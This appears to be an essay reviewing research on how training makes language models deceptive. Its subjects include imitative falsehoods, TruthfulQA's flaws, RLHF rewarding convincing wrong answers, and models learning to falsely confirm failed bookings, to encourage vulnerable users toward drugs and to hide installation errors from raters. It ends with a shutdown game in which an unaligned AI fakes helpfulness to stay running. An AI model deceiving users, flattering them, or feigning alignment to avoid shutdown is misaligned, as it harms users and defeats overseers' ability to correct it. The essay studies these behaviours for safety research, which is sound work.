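*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls a false answer an *imitative falsehood* if it has a high likelihood on the model's training distribution. Other false answers occur because the model has not learned that distribution well enough. For example, GPT-3 answered that 1,241 × 123 is 14,812, but the correct product is 152,643. A larger model fits its training text more closely, so it should get better at multiplication but also repeat popular misconceptions from that text more often.

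Filtering the data, as OpenAI did for GPT-3, only partly solves the problem, because a well-edited page can still be wrong. Even someone with a perfect list of falsehoods would struggle to remove them all, because novels contain many, and a page explaining that broken mirrors are harmless has to mention the superstition.

Even perfectly accurate data wouldn't prevent every falsehood. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that if a model cannot distinguish incorrect statements from facts, statistical pressure in training will make it produce some incorrect ones. They also blame the way developers grade models. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a model with a one-in-four chance of being right averages 0.25 by guessing and 0 by answering "I don't know". If a wrong answer scored −1, the same guess would average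 −0.5. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the scoring of existing benchmarks to change.

### TruthfulQA, then and now

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. Lin and colleagues wrote the questions, which cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. They tested their first questions on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" passes. Lin and colleagues scored informativeness separately.

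The best model tested, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58% of the questions, while a person with internet access was truthful on 94%. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's, so most of the model's truthful answers were uninformative.

Larger models were generally less truthful. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. When Lin and colleagues asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered "You smash a mirror", and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

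The largest GPT-3's low score partly reflects how Lin and colleagues chose the questions, since they had thrown out many that it answered correctly. But they hadn't used GPT-Neo/J to choose questions, and its larger versions also scored lower than its smaller ones. The form of the questions is unlikely to explain this trend, because larger models outperformed smaller ones when one to three words in some questions were changed to turn them into ordinary trivia or common sense questions.

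The trend has not lasted. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 update to the benchmark, reports that among newer models, larger ones seem to do better on TruthfulQA, even among *base models*, which have had only the initial training to predict text. This is less certain when models write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model tested, was probably close to human performance.

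High scores on the multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA are hard to interpret. The original version gave one correct answer and four or five incorrect ones, several of which often paraphrased each other. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% without seeing the questions. The 2025 update therefore offers just two answers per question. Nearly all models scored higher with two options than with the full list, and this was presented as evidence that they had not been exploiting the flaw to any great extent. It is weak evidence, since guessing alone scores 50% with two options and about 20% with five.

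The two-answer version has its own flaw, which is that surface features of the answers help reveal which ones are true. In *Judging by the Cover* (2026), Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues trained a classifier on six such features, including length, hedging and the number of negations. It picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy, again without using the questions. The paper's project page reports that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones, partly because the right answer to a question about a myth is often "no". Removing 314 of the 790 pairs cut the classifier's accuracy to 52.2% and left the ranking of 14 open models largely unchanged. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) also cites evidence that the test material has appeared in models' training data. TruthfulQA is still widely used, but a good score on it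 is no longer strong evidence that a model resists imitative falsehoods.

### Whether an imitated falsehood can be deceptive

GPT-3 told Lin and colleagues that coughing can help stop a heart attack. Someone who believed this might cough instead of calling an ambulance. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the answer would be deceptive if her response made sense given what the answer meant, that meaning was false, and her response benefited the model. The first two conditions are met, but the third isn't. In pure next-word training, the loss depends only on text that people have already written, so nothing she does after reading the answer can change it. The answer is therefore an error, however many people it misleads. A guilt trip that a model has copied from somebody's messages isn't manipulation either, because the definition of manipulation has the same benefit condition.

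Imitative falsehoods, which are false statements that the training objective favours, are awkward for Kenton and colleagues, who trace deception and manipulation to mistakes in training data as well as in rewards. They separated deception from error partly because designers can change what benefits a system. But imitative falsehoods count as errors, and designers can also change the training objective that favours them.

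The 2021 definition also counts a reader's response as a benefit to the model if it serves the model's mesa-objective. A text predictor might, for instance, have learned to seek its readers' agreement. But a model can predict text without such an objective, and the answer about coughing isn't evidence of one, because imitation already explains it. A model that repeated the myth only to people likely to believe it would be better evidence. If the model's only objective is accurate prediction, readers' responses don't serve that objective either.

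Most chatbots also go through later training that rewards them for human approval, so readers' responses do affect the reward. A falsehood that the model first learned by imitation can then become a deception if the model keeps repeating it because people approve of it. With popular misconceptions, later training seems mostly to have made models less likely to repeat them. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* found that base models score substantially worse than chat models with similar general abilities.

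Carroll and colleagues argue that to tell what benefits a system, one has to look at its entire training setup and not only its objective. Their reason is that when a model imitates manipulative text, the problem comes from the data. They define a system as having an incentive to do something if doing it raises its reward or lowers its loss in training. A text predictor therefore has an incentive to produce a guilt trip wherever a person would have written one.

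Training gives the model an incentive to write a guilt-inducing sentence, but the loss does not depend on whether anyone feels guilty. The training setup therefore explains the behaviour without meeting the 2021 benefit condition. Kenton and colleagues could widen the condition to cover any output that lowers the loss, but it would then no longer separate deception from error. Under the wider condition, a model that repeated the innocently mistaken claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis would be as deceptive as one that repeated a swindler's patter.

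The training data might support a narrower distinction between deception and error. Some false sentences are common on the web because they influence readers. A shop may falsely write "only two left in stock" to make people hurry, while most people who say that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis presumably believe it. A model's copy of the shop's claim exists partly because the original misled buyers. It could therefore count as deceptive under Artiga and Paternotte's definition, which depends on function, even if the model gains nothing. The knuckle claim would still be an error. Applying this test would require finding out where in the training text a sentence came from and why people wrote it, which would be very hard for a model trained on much of the web.

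*AI Deception* loosens the benefit condition to "actual or potential" gain, and puts imitation of data on the lowest rung of its "deception ladder". Potential gain makes sense if developers are going to train the model on people's responses, but otherwise it is hard to say what the model could gain.

### Fine-tuning on wrong answers

Bad data can also affect what a model says about subjects that aren't in the data. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned finished models, meaning they trained them further, on insecure computer code. The models then behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code, which the researchers called *emergent misalignment*.

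Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, tested whether dishonesty spreads in the same way. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on insecure code, wrong mathematics or wrong medical advice, and compared the results with fine-tuning on correct versions. One of their two tests, MASK, compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its statements under pressure, for example when it has to sell a product found to contain harmful substances. The other, DeceptionBench, also examines the model's written reasoning and counts how often its final answer contradicts what it appears to believe.

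On one part of MASK, the honesty score was 34.3 after wrong mathematics and 56.9 after correct mathematics. For medical advice the scores were 38.0 and 55.1. On another part, wrong mathematics had the opposite effect. The DeceptionBench results were also uneven. The original model had a deception rate of 26.94%, and the fine-tuned models had these:

| Fine-tuning data | Correct | Subtly wrong | Severely wrong |
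|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 24.67% | 31.61% | 26.79% |
| Mathematics | 24.00% | 24.29% | 31.07% |
| Medical advice | 22.16% | 29.38% | 34.46% |

These percentages fit a test of about 180 items. On a test of that size, the results after training on correct and on severely wrong medical advice would differ by about 22 answers, which is more than chance would easily produce. But training on the most insecure code left the model's result about the same as before.

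Hu and colleagues also mixed wrong medical answers into ordinary training examples, as might happen by accident. They report that 1% wrong answers lowered the MASK honesty score of another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by 25% compared with the original model, and Llama's by 8%. On DeceptionBench, Qwen's deception rate rose from 18.89% with no wrong answers to 22.78% with 2% and 26.26% with 20%. The rise to 22.78% amounts to only about seven answers. Llama's rate fell from 25.70% with no wrong answers to 21.11% with 5%. The models' scores for general knowledge, mathematics and programming hardly fell, so a developer who ran only the usual tests would not notice any change.

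Wrong medical advice contains nothing about hiding a product's faults, so these models were not just repeating their training text. This suggests a second way that bad data can lead to dishonest output, although the evidence is mixed and comes from small models. Neither test measures whether anyone's response benefits the model, so the evidence concerns dishonesty, meaning statements the model doesn't appear to believe, rather than deception as Kenton and colleagues define it.

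### Training on model output

Kenton and colleagues correctly predicted that model output would end up in training data. Some of it arrives through the web, but developers now also deliberately train models on other models' answers. For example, Alpaca, the set of ordinary examples that Hu and colleagues used in the mixtures above, consists largely of text that an OpenAI model wrote.

Whether this makes models more confident in their own output, as Kenton and colleagues also predicted, depends on how people generate the text. Return to the superstition about mirrors, which 60% of texts repeat, and let a fifth of each new training set come from the previous model while the rest resembles the previous set. If people always take the model's most probable continuation, all of its output repeats the superstition, and the share rises to

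$$0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.68,$$

then to about 0.74 and eventually towards 1. This is the feedback loop that Kenton and colleagues had in mind. If the software instead picks continuations at random according to their probabilities, the share stays at 60% on average. And if later training has taught the model to reject the superstition, the share falls to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the next model will consider broken glass more likely than bad luck. Truthful chatbot output might be one reason why newer base models do better on TruthfulQA, though better filtering or contamination could also explain it.

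The outputs developers select for training also matter. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues had Llama act as a therapist in about 20,000 conversations with users simulated by GPT-4o mini. Some of these users were "biased", for instance a recovering alcoholic who wanted encouragement to drink. The users rated Llama's replies, and Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on the 10,000 conversations with the highest ratings. With no biased users, its deception rate on DeceptionBench was 27.93%, barely above the original 26.94%. The rate was 30.51% with 10% biased users and 28.84% with 20%, differences small enough to be chance. It rose more substantially, to 36.52%, when all the users were biased and the model was trained on the replies they liked best.

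## How misspecified objectives reward deception and manipulation

When developers train a language model on people's ratings, readers' reactions become part of its objective. The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), by Nisan Stiennon and others at OpenAI, describes the procedure for a model that summarises Reddit posts. People pick the better summary from each pair, and the researchers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict these choices. They then use reinforcement learning to train the summariser to write summaries that the reward model scores highly.

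### How approval can reward a wrong answer

The difference between two outputs' scores is an estimate of the log odds that people would prefer one to the other. Suppose that raters choose a confident wrong answer over an honest "I'm not sure" 70% of the time, because the wrong answer looks right. A reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will score the wrong answer higher by

$$r_{\text{wrong}} - r_{\text{unsure}} = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85.$$

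Training can turn this modest preference into a strong habit. Developers usually penalise the model for departing from its original behaviour. In the standard form of this penalty, with weight *β*, the best policy multiplies the original odds of the wrong answer by $e^{0.85/\beta}$. If *β* is 0.2 and the model originally gave the wrong answer one time in ten, the new odds are

$$\frac{1}{9} \times \left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{5} \approx 7.7,$$

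so it now gives the wrong answer about 88% of the time. The reward model has made no mistake here. The designers wanted true answers, and their objective asked for answers that people prefer.

A model can raise its approval by being right more often or by making its wrong answers more convincing. If a proportion *c* of its answers are right, and raters approve a proportion *a* of the right answers and *w* of the wrong ones, its average approval is

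$$A = ca + (1-c)w.$$

Suppose a model gets half its answers right, and raters approve 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. If the model instead gets 60% of its answers right, overall approval rises by 3 percentage points. If its accuracy stays the same but raters come to approve 60% of its wrong answers, approval rises by 5 points. On hard problems, making wrong answers more convincing may also be much easier than getting more answers right. It also weakens the incentive to be right, because it narrows the gap between the approval rates for right and wrong answers.

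A language model trained on human approval plainly meets Kenton and colleagues' benefit condition, which a pure text predictor fails. When a rater approves a wrong answer, which would be appropriate if the answer were right, the approval leads to higher reward for the model. The reward usually comes indirectly, through a reward model that also scores outputs nobody has read and gives high scores to the kinds of output people approved before.

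*Feedback tampering* means influencing the people who give feedback so that reward rises without the system doing the task any better. A mild case is writing a wrong answer so that a rater won't notice the mistake. Flattering the rater, or frightening them into a good review, would be more obvious.

### A negotiator and a summariser

Kenton and colleagues' main example of deception by a language agent came from *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), in which Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook trained an agent to bargain over books, hats and balls. Each side knew what the items were worth to itself but not to the other side. Both scored zero if they failed to agree.

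The agent first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. It became fluent but conceded too easily. Lewis and colleagues then had it practise against a fixed copy of the imitator and rewarded it for the points it won. Two imitators playing each other averaged about 5.5 points each, while the agent trained on reward averaged 7.1 to the imitator's 4.2. It lost this advantage against people, averaging 4.3 to their 5.0, and only two-thirds of those negotiations ended in a deal.

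Lewis and colleagues found that their agents sometimes feigned interest in an item that was worth nothing to them, so that they could "compromise" later by giving it up. Suppose the agent asks for the hats, which it doesn't value, and then concedes them in return for the book. This is deception in the 2021 sense, because the partner has made a trade that would be sensible if the agent wanted the hats, and the trade earns the agent points. People in the training dialogues were generally honest, so a model that only imitated them would seldom deceive, but a deceptive remark could still earn a high reward.

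The score counted the negotiator's points regardless of how it won them. Nobody rated its messages for honesty or anything else, so this was not feedback tampering.

Stiennon and others trained several versions of a summariser, each optimised to a different degree against a reward model that predicted human approval. At first, people preferred the more optimised summaries. With further training, predicted approval kept rising while real approval fell, until the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries people liked less. One of these summaries broke into garbled swearing about a policy. Kenton and colleagues treated this as objective gaming, not deception. The summaries exploited flaws in the reward model, but anyone who read them could see that they were bad.

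### More convincing without being more correct

More worryingly, the reward model may inherit people's weaknesses, so that an output that exploits the model also misleads people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and another wrote Python programs. Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters.

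Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program, and asked them to judge outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. The readers had three minutes and could consult the passage, while the programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for them, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. A pilot study had shown that people usually check a program with two or three simple tests.

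| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. If correctness was unchanged, the figures in the first row imply that about 11 of the extra 15.6 points of error came from accepting wrong answers and about 5 from rejecting right ones. In programming, almost all the extra error came from accepting wrong programs.

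The evaluators were no less careful with the outputs written after RLHF. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer than before. But arguments written before RLHF might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, while those written afterwards were more consistent, and the invented evidence in them, including statistics, was more persuasive. Programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs could pass all of these. One program passed every test that an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The program written for the same problem by the model before RLHF passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its mistake was easier to find.

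The programming result is the least surprising of the three, because Wen and colleagues had modelled the reward on people's weak testing. But the Chatbot Arena preferences came from ordinary users, with no such adjustment. Training on them raised the acceptance of wrong answers almost as much as training on judgements of arguments did. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for actual correctness, the models improved and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This supports their view that the imperfect reward was the cause.

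Wen and colleagues call the effect "unintended sophistry" because nobody intended the models to mislead. It meets the 2021 definition whether or not the model could identify its answer as wrong. It was also hard to detect from the model's internal activations. An earlier detector that reads activations was almost perfect at spotting flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but a similar detector did little better than chance on the programs from this experiment.

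### Users who reward bad advice

The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study were trying to be accurate, but ordinary users who click thumbs-up may be expressing something else, such as relief or pleasure at hearing that they are right. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each batch of conversations, they adjusted the model towards the well-rated ones and away from the badly rated ones.

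In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that they could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, to question whether they should travel at all, or to carry on as if it had never tried to book. The false confirmation clearly meets the 2021 definition of deception, because the user's thumbs-up would be appropriate if the ticket had been booked, the ticket was not booked, and the thumbs-up raises the model's reward.

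In another setting, users tell a chatbot therapist about something they are tempted to do, such as take drugs. Williams and colleagues made some users "gameable", meaning that they gave good ratings for encouragement. When only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to pick them out and encourage them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It relied on users' backgrounds, which usually hinted that gameable users were gullible or dependent on the therapist. It could still target gameable users whose backgrounds didn't mention gullibility.

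It is less clear whether encouraging these users counts as manipulation under the 2021 definition. They wanted the drug before the conversation began, and the response that benefits the model is the thumbs-up. The definition applies if a user clicks it because flattery has stopped him from thinking about what is good for him, but he might click it just because he likes being agreed with.

In a third setting, which fits the definition better, simulated users are unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learns to leave out the risks, which makes them much more likely to try it. However, Williams and colleagues had these users enjoy the experience and therefore rate the rest of the conversation more highly, which they admit is unrealistic.

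Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% gameable users, as expected if the bad behaviour appears only with certain people. This may also help explain why Hu and colleagues saw no clear effect when 10% or 20% of users were biased, since they tested their therapist models on a general deception benchmark.

Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write private reasoning before it replied. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. Quite often it showed a willingness to manipulate or deceive the user, supposedly for their own good. In rare cases it gave an openly harmful motive and did not mention the user's well-being. The researchers don't treat this as proof of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how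 the model reached its answer.

None of these users were real, so the experiment doesn't measure how common gameable users are. It does show that a simple training method can find them even when they are rare.

OpenAI ran into a related problem with real users when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive plans, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the combined effect of this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In small trials, users had seemed to like the update. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the episode doesn't show how much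 the ratings contributed, but it shows that a developer can release a model that pleases users in ways the developer itself considers harmful.

### Raters who see only part of the work

The booking model could lie because users did not see the error. As language models take on longer tasks, more of their work is hidden from users. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what RLHF rewards in this situation.

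Let $\vec{s}$ be the full sequence of events, $G(\vec{s})$ its true value to the rater, and $O(\vec{s})$ the part that the rater sees. The rater doesn't know which events took place, so he gives each possible sequence $\vec{s}'$ a probability *B* based on what he saw. The apparent value of $\vec{s}$ is then

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = \sum_{\vec{s}'} B(\vec{s}' \mid O(\vec{s}))\, G(\vec{s}').$$

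If the rater compares outcomes by their apparent value, even with unlimited comparisons RLHF will favour the policy with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$, whether or not it also has the highest average *G*.

One of Lang and colleagues' examples is an agent that installs software and can add a short instruction to its command that suppresses error messages. The rater sees only the log. Some invented values show when hiding errors pays. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10, a failure with a visible error −4, a failure with a hidden error −6, and not trying 0. Half of all attempts succeed, and the log records every success. An agent that attempts the installation openly earns

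$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (-4) = 3$$

on average, and one that hides its errors earns only 2.

When the log is silent, the rater doesn't know whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. If he thinks it hid a failure with probability *p*, a silent log looks worth −6*p* to him. Hiding errors therefore appears to be worth

$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (-6p) = 5 - 3p.$$

This is more than 3 whenever *p* is below 2/3. Even a rater who suspects concealment behind half of all silent logs would train the agent to conceal its failures. The silent log is a case of withholding, which Kenton and colleagues' definition of deception covers.

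Lang and colleagues use the term *deceptive inflation* when a learned policy makes the rater overestimate its results by more, on average, than the best honest policy does, and also has a higher apparent value. They also describe *overjustification*, in which the agent gives up real value to stop the rater underestimating its results. An agent might fill the log with detail the rater doesn't want to read, because a short log would make the rater suspect it had done nothing. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next week's.

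Lang and colleagues prove that when what the rater sees depends only on what happened, and not on chance, at least one of these faults must appear whenever RLHF favours a policy that isn't truly optimal over one that is. The theorem doesn't establish which fault will appear or how serious it will be. It also assumes that the rater compares apparent values consistently, though they expect real raters to do no better.

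Developers could try to account for what raters can't see. Lang and colleagues tested this in four small simulated cases by giving the training procedure an exact description of the rater's beliefs. The procedure learned the best policy in three cases, though they attributed one of these to luck, while ordinary RLHF learned the best policy in none. In practice, nobody has such a description. Even an exact one may not be enough, because the log of a successful installation is the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the rater's choices can't show how much he would mind the suppression.

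A recent model showed the kind of behaviour this analysis would lead us to expect, though nobody has established the cause. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but shelved it after internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on "how it communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

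The model had also become better at finishing tasks instead of stopping short, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, and Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within bounds. Rewarding an agent for finished tasks without checking each step could produce both changes, but OpenAI announced the decision before it had found the cause. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company will investigate and plans to use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. This training will work only if whoever assigns the reward can tell an accurate report from a false one.

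### Competing for buyers, voters and readers

Companies may also train models for results such as sales, where the objective is the audience's choice and not whether the text is true. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Twenty simulated people with different personalities compared two versions of each text, and El and Zou trained the models on the versions that most of this audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the models also learned to predict what the audience thought of each version.

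The summary at the head of El and Zou's paper gives alarming percentages, such as 188.6% more disinformation on social media. These are increases relative to rates that were mostly low, and some of the summary's pairings of a gain with a harm combine results from different models or training methods. The absolute rates, as judged by GPT-4o, give a clearer picture:

| Falsehoods found in | Model | Before training | Trained on preferred texts | With text feedback |
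|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Sales pitches | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Campaign statements | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Campaign statements | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Social media posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Social media posts | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

El and Zou tested the models on sets of 1,024 products, candidates or articles. Assuming each model wrote one text per item, Llama's misleading sales pitches rose from about 23 to 27, a difference that could easily be chance. Qwen's false posts rose from about 17 to 49, which is unlikely to be chance. Llama's false posts became less common, even though its posts also became more popular.

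So training on an audience's choices does not always make a model less truthful. The effect presumably depends on whether false details help win over that audience, which El and Zou didn't test directly. In one example, a trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. The claim is deceptive in the 2021 sense only if it helped to sell the case. Qwen's pitches were misleading more often after training but hardly any more popular, so some of the new falsehoods may have been errors that didn't help its pitches.

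El and Zou had told the models to remain truthful, but the falsehoods appeared anyway. They also checked one result with real people, who preferred the pitches from the trained Llama model in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This confirms that the training made the pitches more appealing to people, but not that the false claims were the reason.

### Separate evaluators

Kenton and colleagues suggested having someone other than the user rate a system's outputs, which should help against targeting. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotators who will judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that most of them share. An independent annotator would also be unlikely to approve a response that encourages someone to take drugs.

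Wen and colleagues' evaluators were independent of any user, but the models' outputs still misled them. Independent evaluators don't have the user's stake in the answer, but they don't gain time or knowledge by being independent. They may even know less than the user about what happened. For example, a traveller eventually finds out that he has no ticket, but an evaluator who reads only the conversation may never find out.

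Williams and colleagues tried a version of this remedy in which GPT-4o-mini reviewed conversations and removed harmful ones before training, which often reduced the harm. In the booking task, it stopped the model from learning to claim false bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling, which the reviewer was less likely to notice. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data worked even less well. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, the therapist model still learned to encourage gameable users, though its scores on standard tests improved.

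Evaluators also have to be able to stop a release. Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to encouraging results from user trials.

### Debate

Kenton and colleagues also proposed debate between two agents as a remedy, though they worried that it would reward the agents for being convincing. In early experiments in 2022, Alicia Parrish and others gave people written arguments for and against answers to hard questions about a passage, and found that the arguments did not help them answer more accurately under time pressure.

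In later experiments, the debaters knew things the judge did not. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Julian Michael and colleagues, people who had read a story debated its meaning before a judge who had not read it. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after questioning a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without any help. Language model judges reached 76%, compared with 48%. Judges also became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, which is encouraging evidence against the 2021 worry. Persuasiveness seems to have helped the debater with the true answer more than the debater with the false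 one.

Wen and colleagues' reading experiment is a useful comparison because it used questions from the same collection, and one of its reward models was trained on human judgements that Khan and colleagues had gathered. In Wen's experiment, a single model argued for its answer unopposed, and training it to be convincing made people's judgements worse. The two studies differ in other ways, including the models and the time allowed, but together they suggest that how well people judge depends on whether anyone has a reason to expose a weak argument.

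Debate has helped most when the debaters can quote a text that the judge hasn't read. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), by Kenton, who had led the 2021 paper, and colleagues, tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with language models as judges. Debate beat a single adviser on every task when the adviser had to argue for an answer chosen at random. It also beat letting the judge answer alone on reading questions where the judge couldn't see the text, but results for that comparison were mixed on tasks such as mathematics, where the judge had the same information as the debaters.

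These experiments mostly measured whether a judge picked the right answer from a short list. Wen and colleagues observe that most research on helping human evaluators, including work on debate, has not tested its methods against subtle errors that mislead people. A debate could expose the booking model's false confirmation only if the opponent could see the tool's error message and show it to the judge.

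## The incentive to deceive in causal models of games

The examples of deception so far mostly come from systems that researchers had already trained. A designer would rather know before training whether an objective rewards deception, which requires a definition precise enough to calculate with. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) proposed one in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*. They call it "somewhat inspired by" Kenton and colleagues' definition, and it likewise makes no reference to beliefs or intentions. But it identifies when one player in a game has an incentive to deceive another, rather than classifying individual messages.

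### Diagrams for one agent and for several

The definition builds on causal influence diagrams, which Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) set out in *Agent Incentives*. These diagrams are graphs of decisions, chance events and utilities (what an agent tries to maximise). An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides, and the other arrows show what causes what.

Suppose a system recommends posts to a user and earns utility from clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both the posts and the opinions affect the clicks. Because a path runs from the system's decision through the opinions to its utility, the system may have what Everitt and colleagues call an *instrumental control incentive* over the opinions. It could gain by making the user's views more extreme if this made their clicks more predictable.

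An earlier analysis, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), had defined incentives more loosely, counting outcomes an agent would like to control but can't, such as the weather for a gardener. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) objected that this overstates the incentives that shape an agent's policy.

The diagrams can also show what an agent would gain from knowing something. The modeller adds an arrow from an unobserved fact to the agent's decision and checks whether the agent's best achievable utility rises. Ward and colleagues adapted this test by drawing the arrow to another agent's decision instead.

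In 2003, Daphne Koller and Brian Milch extended influence diagrams to several agents, giving each agent its own decisions and utilities. Adding probabilities and payoffs turns such a diagram into a *multi-agent influence model*. Each agent follows a *policy*, a rule for choosing based on what it observes. A policy is a *best response* if no other policy would give the agent a higher average payoff, given the other agents' policies. If every agent's policy is a best response to the others, the policies form a *Nash equilibrium*.

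Incentives are harder to analyse when there are several agents, because the agents adapt to each other. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out that an adversary may behave more cautiously if it knows you have more information, so the extra information can leave you worse off.

### The shutdown game

Ward and colleagues explain their definitions with a game adapted from one that Cho and Kreps published in 1987. An AI, *S*, is either aligned with a human's preferences (*V* = 1) or unaligned (*V* = −1), with equal probability. The AI knows which it is, but the human, *T*, does not. The AI either helps ($D_S = 1$) or refuses ($D_S = -1$). The human sees what it does, then either leaves it running ($D_T = 1$) or shuts it down ($D_T = -1$). Their payoffs are

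$$U_S = V D_S + 10 D_T, \qquad U_T = V D_T.$$

An aligned AI gains 1 unit of utility by helping and an unaligned AI gains 1 by refusing, but staying on is worth ten times as much to either one. The human wants to shut the AI down only if it is unaligned.

Suppose the AI helps if it is aligned and refuses if it isn't. The human's best response is to shut it down when it refuses. An aligned AI then gets 1 + 10 = 11 and an unaligned one gets 1 − 10 = −9, for an average of 1. If the unaligned AI helps too, it loses 2 points on the task but gains 20 by staying on, so it gets 9 and the average rises to 10.

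| AI's policy | Human's response | AI's average payoff | Human's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help only if aligned | Shut it down if it refuses | 1 | 1 |
| Always help | Leave it on, since it never refuses | 10 | 0 |

Always helping is the AI's best response to a human who shuts down only AIs that refuse. Since every AI then helps, the human learns nothing about an AI's type from its help, and her expected payoff is 0 whether she leaves it on or shuts it down. Her policy is therefore also a best response, though not the only one, and the two policies form a Nash equilibrium.

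### Influence, signalling and deception

Ward and colleagues define three incentives, each building on the one before. At a given equilibrium:

1. *S* has an incentive to *influence* a variable if there is a policy that is not a best response for *S* and that would have changed the variable, whichever best responses the other players then chose.
2. *S* has an incentive to *signal V* to *T* if *S* has an incentive to influence *T*'s decision, but would have no such incentive at any equilibrium of the game in which *T* observes *V*.
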